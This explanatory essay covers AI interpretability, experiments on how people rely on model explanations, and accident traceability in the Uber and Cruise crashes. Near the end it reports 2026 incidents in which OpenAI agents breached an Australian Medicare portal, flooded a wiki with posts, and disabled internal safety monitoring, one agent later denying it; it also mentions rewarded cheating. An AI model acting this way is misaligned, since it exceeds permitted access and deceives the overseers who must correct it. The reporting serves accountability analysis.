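Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network from its internal computations. They record the activations, the numbers that pass between the layers, and look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as "Paris" or "this sentence is negative". They then alter those patterns to see what else changes. This could reveal what a model does even when the explanation it gives is wrong.

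In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the researchers found in the network.

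The researchers traced a simplified substitute for parts of the network, and they reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work without the model's parameters, which most leading companies keep secret.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field as of November 2026. Hopeful researchers still think internal evidence can help people understand models better and control them more reliably. Some want a complete account of how a network computes, while others want methods that help with one specific safety task. They can point to the field's progress from toy networks to extracting interpretable patterns from models with billions of parameters by 2024. But Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the most serious failures, and they warn that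 partial or incorrect explanations can create false confidence.

Sceptics have revived the sanity checks of 2018. Much recent work relies on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. A separate language model often scores how easy these patterns are to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that these scores can be high even for networks with random parameters.

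In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These versions scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that trained autoencoders find something real, though this doesn't prove that they find nothing real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, recommends comparing every finding with what the same method produces on a randomised network.

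### Whether finding the cause allows a correction

An internal explanation would be most valuable as a remedy if it let engineers fix the fault. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical triage, deciding which patients need urgent care, using 400 short patient descriptions. Of these, 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose language model, flagged only 65 of the 144.

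The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to recognise the hazards. When given one hazardous and one harmless case, the probe scored the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model had nearly all the information it needed but did not act on it.

That figure may overstate the model's ability. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would score about 83%.

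The team next tried to correct the missed hazards by altering the model's activations as it ran. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computations through thousands of labelled medical concepts that people can adjust.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Adjust random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
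| Amplify hazard patterns from a sparse autoencoder (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push activations at one layer towards those of detected hazards (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Push harder in a direction found by comparing detected and missed hazards (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last method raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144, leaving 44% undetected. In Steerling-8B, changing the relevant readable concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The autoencoder found 3,695 patterns associated with hazards, but amplifying the top 20 changed no detections.

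Both models are small, and the team trained its autoencoder on only 400 cases, so better tools might do more on a larger model. Earlier work was also more encouraging. In 2023, Li and colleagues made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activations. The triage results concern attempts to steer a model as it runs, but engineers have other options. For example, a hospital could use the probe as an alarm, provided that it still worked on real patients. Even so, changing a pattern that reliably accompanies an error may do little to correct the error.

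### Faithful explanations of bad decisions

An unfaithful explanation can harm someone directly. If Birch's letter cites debt but the model's output depended on something else, the applicant might spend £3,000 paying off a loan and then be refused again. A regulator with access to the model could test for this by improving the factor named in each of a sample of refusal letters and rerunning the applications. If the outcome rarely changes, following the letters' advice would rarely help applicants.

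The number of people harmed is harder to establish. The hint studies used exam questions, so their disclosure rates can't be converted into rates of wrongful refusals or missed diagnoses. That would require knowing how often hidden influences change real decisions, how many people rely on the explanations, and what they lose as a result. A bank could start by recording which applicants followed the advice in its refusal letter and reapplied, and whether they then got the loan.

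Tests of faithfulness also don't show whether the decision was right. Cedar Bank's letter described its scorecard's calculation exactly, but the missed payment belonged to someone else. An explanation of the pneumonia model could faithfully describe its rule about asthma even though the rule was dangerous. To find such harms, someone has to compare the bank's records with the applicant's real payments, or follow the patients to see who recovered.

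## Experiments on people who are shown a model's workings

A faithful explanation prevents harm only if it leads somebody to make a better decision. To test this, researchers give people a task and advice from a model, and show some groups the reasons behind the advice. They then check how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice (over-reliance). People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to these results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning that readers find it coherent and understandable, from its utility, meaning that it helps them achieve their goals.

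### Guessing apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from an online job site. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see how much each feature added to the price, while for others the model was a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one, so almost any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

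In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of twelve apartments. About a fifth of the people had no model. The others first guessed what their model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the two-feature model more closely would have helped them, because the model alone was more accurate, on average, than the people who used it.

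The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this price than people who could not. Results for a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, were mixed.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, because someone busy with a column of figures may not notice that the apartment is unusual. Their later experiments mostly support this explanation.

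| Experiment | People | What changed | Did visible workings make the large mistake harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about the odd layout | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

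An unplanned analysis of the first two experiments supports the same conclusion. People who saw all the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

The harm therefore depends on how and when people see the workings, and a one-line warning can remove it. Because the model was simple, the researchers could also see that it put a high value on bathrooms regardless of the rest of the apartment, and they used this to invent an apartment that it would misprice. Information that distracts someone making twelve estimates in a row can help a specialist looking for faults. At Cedar Bank, an analyst with a free afternoon might find a bad rule in the scorecard, while a clerk who sees the same scorecard beside every application might overlook a typing error.

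### Explanations in fluent prose

Most people now get explanations from language models, which give a paragraph of reasons rather than a list of weights. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave reasons for the answer but might not have described how a model had reached it.

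| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: people who agreed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong: people who agreed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

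Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a share a of its answers are right, and an explanation raises agreement with right answers by p percentage points and with wrong answers by q. On a yes-or-no question, people's accuracy changes by ap − (1 − a)q. For Theta this is 0.5 × 11.0 − 0.5 × 4.6 = 3.2 points, so explanations helped slightly. If agreement changed by the same amounts with a system that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be about 9.4 points. People would then be right about 72% of the time, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer without reading an explanation. The explanation would also still make them more likely to accept the wrong answers, which are the ones that need a remedy.

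Earlier research had mostly missed this problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed recent experiments in which explanations had made people more accurate. In every case, the AI alone would have been more accurate still, so anything that led people to follow it more would have looked helpful. They therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. They recruited 1,626 people, and those who passed the screening either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT).

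On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, which was better than either alone. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation, they reached 88%. The book reviews and logic questions gave the same result, with no significant benefit from explanations. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes.

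Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI's advice less often on those examples, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, because someone who doubts the advice still has to find the right answer.

More persuasive explanations did not help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a few facts whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, supplied a prediction alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and an exploratory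 analysis suggested that much of the increase across the explanation groups came from people following wrong predictions. The extreme style did not increase reliance further, and it made people slower.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might do better, because they know the subject and can recognise a bad reason. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were saliency maps of the chest X-rays.

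Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older. In principle, the maps could have revealed the bias by marking areas irrelevant to the disease.

Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw the ordinary model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions. Explanations did not significantly reduce this drop, although the experiment tested only one kind of explanation. The clinicians' expertise did not protect them from the biased model. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that researchers still had a lot to do to develop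 better explanation tools.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment in which saliency maps also added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw the map. The second increase was not statistically significant.

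The best evidence that explanations help clinicians comes from a study of written reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with scans to each of 101 American radiologists. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw the list of five were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone.

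Spitzer and colleagues think the written steps helped radiologists judge when to trust the advice. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so some of the benefit probably came from better advice. The step-by-step format kept an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

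There is little sign that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists catch more errors than a diagnosis with no explanation. They accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses when shown the reasoning, and 25% to 31% when shown only the diagnosis. They did much worse with the list of five, accepting its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong.

### Reasons that persuade without informing

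People often miss faults in written reasoning even when asked to look for them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers had planted errors in most of the reasoning texts, and they asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

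| Planted error | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Omissions were the hardest faults to notice and the most common in the reasoning that six real models produced. This makes the hint experiments more worrying, because readers see no error when a model leaves a decisive influence out of its reasoning. A confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone, but it didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. Their trust closely tracked whether they agreed with the verdict.

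A much older experiment suggests that a reason can persuade people even when it has no content. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting to use a library photocopier. Weller cites the results for a small request, in which the person had five pages to copy, but the empty reason had no effect when the person had twenty.

| Reason | People who agreed, five pages | People who agreed, twenty pages |
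|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

These percentages are rough because the study had only 120 people in six groups. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people did pay attention to the reason. They agreed less often when the person asking just didn't want to wait than when that person had a problem outside their control. An empty reason probably works best when people have little to lose, as with a film recommendation. Someone refused a bank loan has more cause to read the reason closely.

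Weller uses the photocopier study to warn that the audience of an explanation may not be its beneficiary. When an engineer studies a model to repair it, the engineer is the audience and the model's users benefit too. But when a company explains a decision to keep customers comfortable using its product, or to get them to buy something, the customer is the audience and the company is the beneficiary. This can happen even when the explanation is faithful, because the company can choose among many true reasons. If Birch Bank had five true reasons for refusing an applicant, it could give the one that produced the fewest complaints.

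Kim and colleagues found that when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question. When it included an explanation, only 27.6% did. The drop was about as large when the answer was right. A company saves money when people ask fewer follow-up questions, but its mistakes also go uncorrected.

More detail about how a system works can reduce people's trust in it. In 2016 René Kizilcec studied 103 students on an online course who marked one another's work. An algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or generous markers. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also got an explanation of how the adjustment worked. When they saw more detail, including the original marks, trust fell again. For students who got the mark they expected, the amount of information made little difference. A company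 that wanted to maximise trust would therefore give only the short explanation. But the original marks may have given students a good reason to distrust the adjustment, so the loss of trust does not mean that the fuller disclosure failed.

### Making mistakes cheap to check

In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people rely too much on AI when checking its advice takes more effort than it seems worth. They tested this with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, whose explanations showed its path. The explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where it takes a long time to find the way out but only a moment to see that the AI's path runs through a wall. They made little difference in easy mazes, because people could check the answer quickly without them. People also relied less on wrong advice when the reward for a right answer was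 higher.

This may explain why explanations worked so differently in the two tasks in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The first was a visual puzzle with a missing panel. Twenty-seven people were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation as well. Their confidence rose only with the explanation. A second experiment on such puzzles, with 100 people, also found no significant benefit from explanations over the AI's answer alone.

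The other task used LSAT logic questions, with ChatGPT answers that were right 60% of the time. Twenty people received each form of help.

| Help | Overall accuracy | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
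| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, which few other explanations have done. A reader can compare a written argument with the text of a logic question line by line, but a verbal account of a visual pattern may be nearly as hard to check as the puzzle itself. The quality of the explanation also seems to matter. ChatGPT's explanations worked much better than the expert ones, which came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues and had not helped significantly there. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers, and groups of 20 are too small to settle the question.

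Theta's explanations sometimes contradicted themselves, which made its answers easier to check. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, 69.7% of people agreed with it, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions for readers.

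Links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. This difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, but false or broken links could make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

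Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal so that it contained less carbohydrate. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to request it. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, and they worked better for people who enjoy demanding mental tasks. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction may reject the one that best protects its customers. The third apartment experiment is consistent with the reduction in over-reliance, since visible workings did no measurable harm once people had made their own estimates.

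### The average effect

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination also did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to the results.

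Most of these experiments were not designed to isolate the effect of explanations, and all of them appeared before mid-2023, so they include little reasoning from language models. A smaller 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues addressed explanations directly. According to Marusich and colleagues, it found that adding explanations to an AI's prediction often does not improve people's decisions. Marusich and colleagues also cite an exception, a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival in which explanations did help.

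An average effect of about zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. Explanations helped people catch mistakes in the maze and LSAT experiments, but made people more likely to accept mistakes in the beer review experiments. A hospital choosing a display for its staff would learn more from a test on its own cases, including some the system gets wrong, than from the average.

### Laboratory tasks and real decisions

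Because researchers assign people to groups at random, they can usually attribute a difference in decisions to the explanation. This evidence is enough to refute the assumption that people who see a model's reasons will reliably catch its mistakes. It is harder to estimate how many patients or borrowers are harmed when people rely too much on a model.

One difficulty with these experiments is how often the AI is wrong. Theta was wrong half the time and the AI in the LSAT experiment 40% of the time, to give researchers enough errors to study. A diagnostic system in a hospital might be wrong in one case out of fifty. Doctors might then stop checking, or they might learn over several months which cases it handles badly. A fifteen-minute experiment can't show which would happen. At the other extreme, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*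 reported a favourable result but tested only correct advice, so it could not have detected over-reliance.

The setting also changes how people behave. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT, participants opened sources in 63.8% of cases. In the online experiment with Theta, the figure was 25.8%. Park and colleagues asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Ordinary users are not asked this, so they probably notice even fewer omissions. A radiologist responsible for a real patient may be more careful than one in a study, but also more tired.

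Much of the research is weak or old. In the review of medical imaging that described the neurosurgeons, only eight studies (15.7%) had a low risk of bias. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were far behind the leading models of late 2026. Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with those of newer models and expected people to respond to them in much the same way. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for people to notice.

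Researchers also need tasks with a known right answer, such as a sale price or a confirmed diagnosis, and a refused loan has none. Participants in these experiments were mostly in the position of the loan officer, who can accept or reject the model's advice. The applicant whom Alder refused has no such choice and needs to know whether the bank made a mistake and how to get it corrected. Experiments on apartment prices and logic questions provide little evidence about which explanation would help with that.

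## Accident records: what traceability settles

The purpose of traceability is to let accident investigators find out what a system did and whose decisions led to it. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a good test of traceability because the car recorded its decisions in detail and an independent agency published them.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg (named in KPBS, 2019) as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

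The car was travelling at 44 mph and could have stopped in about 2.1 seconds under full braking. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
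| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle, for example, would normally continue along its lane. But whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also never assigned the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

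The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the 7 m/s² Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software could recheck the hazard and the human operator could take over, but the software did not alert her. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

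Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Steady braking at 7 m/s² over that distance would have slowed it to about 17 mph. A separate limit on how quickly braking could increase would have removed most of that benefit, but Uber had chosen that limit too.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

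The operator told investigators that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such activity. Her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. Without these records, investigators would have had little evidence to check her account against.

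### What happened to Uber, the operator and the family

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash. Uber had already stopped testing everywhere, and it resumed that December with different software and procedures. The software now kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for jaywalkers and braked without the delay, even when braking could only soften the impact. Volvo's system stayed on, and each car carried two employees. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The company made these changes after internal and external reviews and meetings with the NTSB, almost a year before the agency's final report.

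In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company agreed the following year to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. The NTSB had not published any findings by then, so its reconstruction can't have helped the family. Federal law also bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, though a court could have ordered Uber to hand over the underlying data. The prospect of such an order may have encouraged Uber to settle quickly.

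The early steps from disclosure to remedy worked well in this case. Uber gave investigators the data, and they understood it and judged the design. But the NTSB can only make recommendations. It urged Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test and explain how they would deal with inattentive operators, and noted that the state had done nothing of the kind in the 20 months since the crash. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to make developers' voluntary safety reports compulsory. NHTSA (2020) replied within the 90 days the NTSB (2019) had requested, but the reports remained voluntary for years. The records led to safer test cars at Uber, but not to binding rules for other companies.

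### A log and a record of decisions

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that traceability requires more than establishing how a system worked. It also requires a record of how people created the system and for what purpose, so that someone can explain why it behaves as it does.

The car's log could show that the software held back the brakes for a second, but investigators had to get the reasons for the delay from Uber and Volvo.

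| What contributed to the crash | Uber's decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not brake for one second | Delay emergency braking | False alarms might cause violent braking |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Disable it during automated driving | The two systems' radars might interfere, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands |
| The operator was alone | Reduce the crew from two to one in autumn 2017 | Uber could test more cars, and a new tablet had simplified the second person's job |

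A log of the last six seconds would have implicated mainly the operator and the software, but the company made the decisions behind both. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber's cameras could have revealed the phone use earlier, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The car's records would probably score well on the IEEE 7001 scale for accident investigators, but they could not help prevent a crash while nobody reviewed them.

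The NTSB mostly attributed design decisions to Uber's test division rather than to particular engineers or managers. That suits an agency whose job is to prevent accidents, not assign blame, but it leaves the record less complete than Alder Bank's file, which names the manager who approved the cut-off.

Who is held responsible also depends on what counts as a fault. In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018), the security researchers Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes define accountability as a protocol's ability to identify every party whose deviation from the rules caused a violation. If investigators had applied this test in Tempe, they would have identified the operator, who broke Uber's ban on phones, but not the braking software, which did what Uber had designed it to do. Investigators can question the rules themselves only if they have a record of the kind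 Kroll describes.

### The video that regulators did not see in full

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

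Cruise had a 45-second video that included the dragging. Cruise later said, citing a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, that its staff played the video, or tried to, for regulators the day after the accident. According to the review, as quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, connection problems prevented some officials from seeing the crucial part, and the staff did not mention it aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that Cruise had shown it only part of the accident, according to Luu's notes on the review. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

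So the failure came at the first step, getting the information to the regulator. A better recorder would not have helped, but telling the regulator about the dragging, even in one spoken sentence, might have.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and read more than 200,000 documents. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators at the briefings. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's (Smith 2024). An investigator hired by a company can trace decisions inside it, but an outsider has reason to ask what the investigation left out.

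The justice department and the financial regulator were investigating Cruise by January 2024, Smart Cities Dive reported. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the taxi service the following month. Both fines punished Cruise for omissions in its reports rather than for the software's mistake, so other companies have a reason to hand over their records.

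### AI agents in 2026

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that months passed before OpenAI noticed them or made them public.

One of these agents, which was researching medical spending, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

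- On 19 June, the agent entered the portal and retrieved some non-public data.
- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review that covered billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.
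- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff noticed it.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinator.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay. The records were good enough to reconstruct the breach, but nobody at OpenAI found it in them for almost two months. A reporting deadline would solve only part of this problem. Under a European code described in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. A similar rule could have removed most of the 29 days of delay after OpenAI found the breach, but none of the 54 days before that.

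Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident through records the company involved does not control. In September, researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The pages had been deleted, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

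Even prompt and complete records may not explain an agent's behaviour. In October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during their tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent later denied doing so. OpenAI could describe what the agents did but could not satisfactorily explain why, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026).

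This problem is harder than the one in Tempe, where Uber's engineers had written the one-second delay into the software and could be asked about it. An agent's reasons for a particular action come from its training, and no engineer writes them. Some agents in the published cases questioned in their written reasoning whether their actions were ethical and then went ahead, but such reasoning does not reliably show what produced the behaviour.

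Investigators can still trace the choices that people made about an agent, such as which actions its training rewarded and what it could access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks that training probably rewarded successful cheating in an earlier incident because the scoring program did not detect it. Training records could help test this hypothesis about a design choice. OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which could prevent a similar breach even if nobody learns why the first one happened.

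### Why the system works better in aviation

Supporters of traceability often point to aviation, where investigators share what they learn from a crash and manufacturers change their designs. For example, two Boeing 737s crashed in 1991 and 1994, killing everyone on board. The flight recorders did not record the rudder's position, and the National Transportation Safety Board could not at first determine the cause of the earlier crash. The board eventually concluded that a valve had probably jammed and driven the rudder the wrong way. The Federal Aviation Administration required airlines to record more data, including rudder position, and later ordered them to install a redesigned rudder control system across the fleet.

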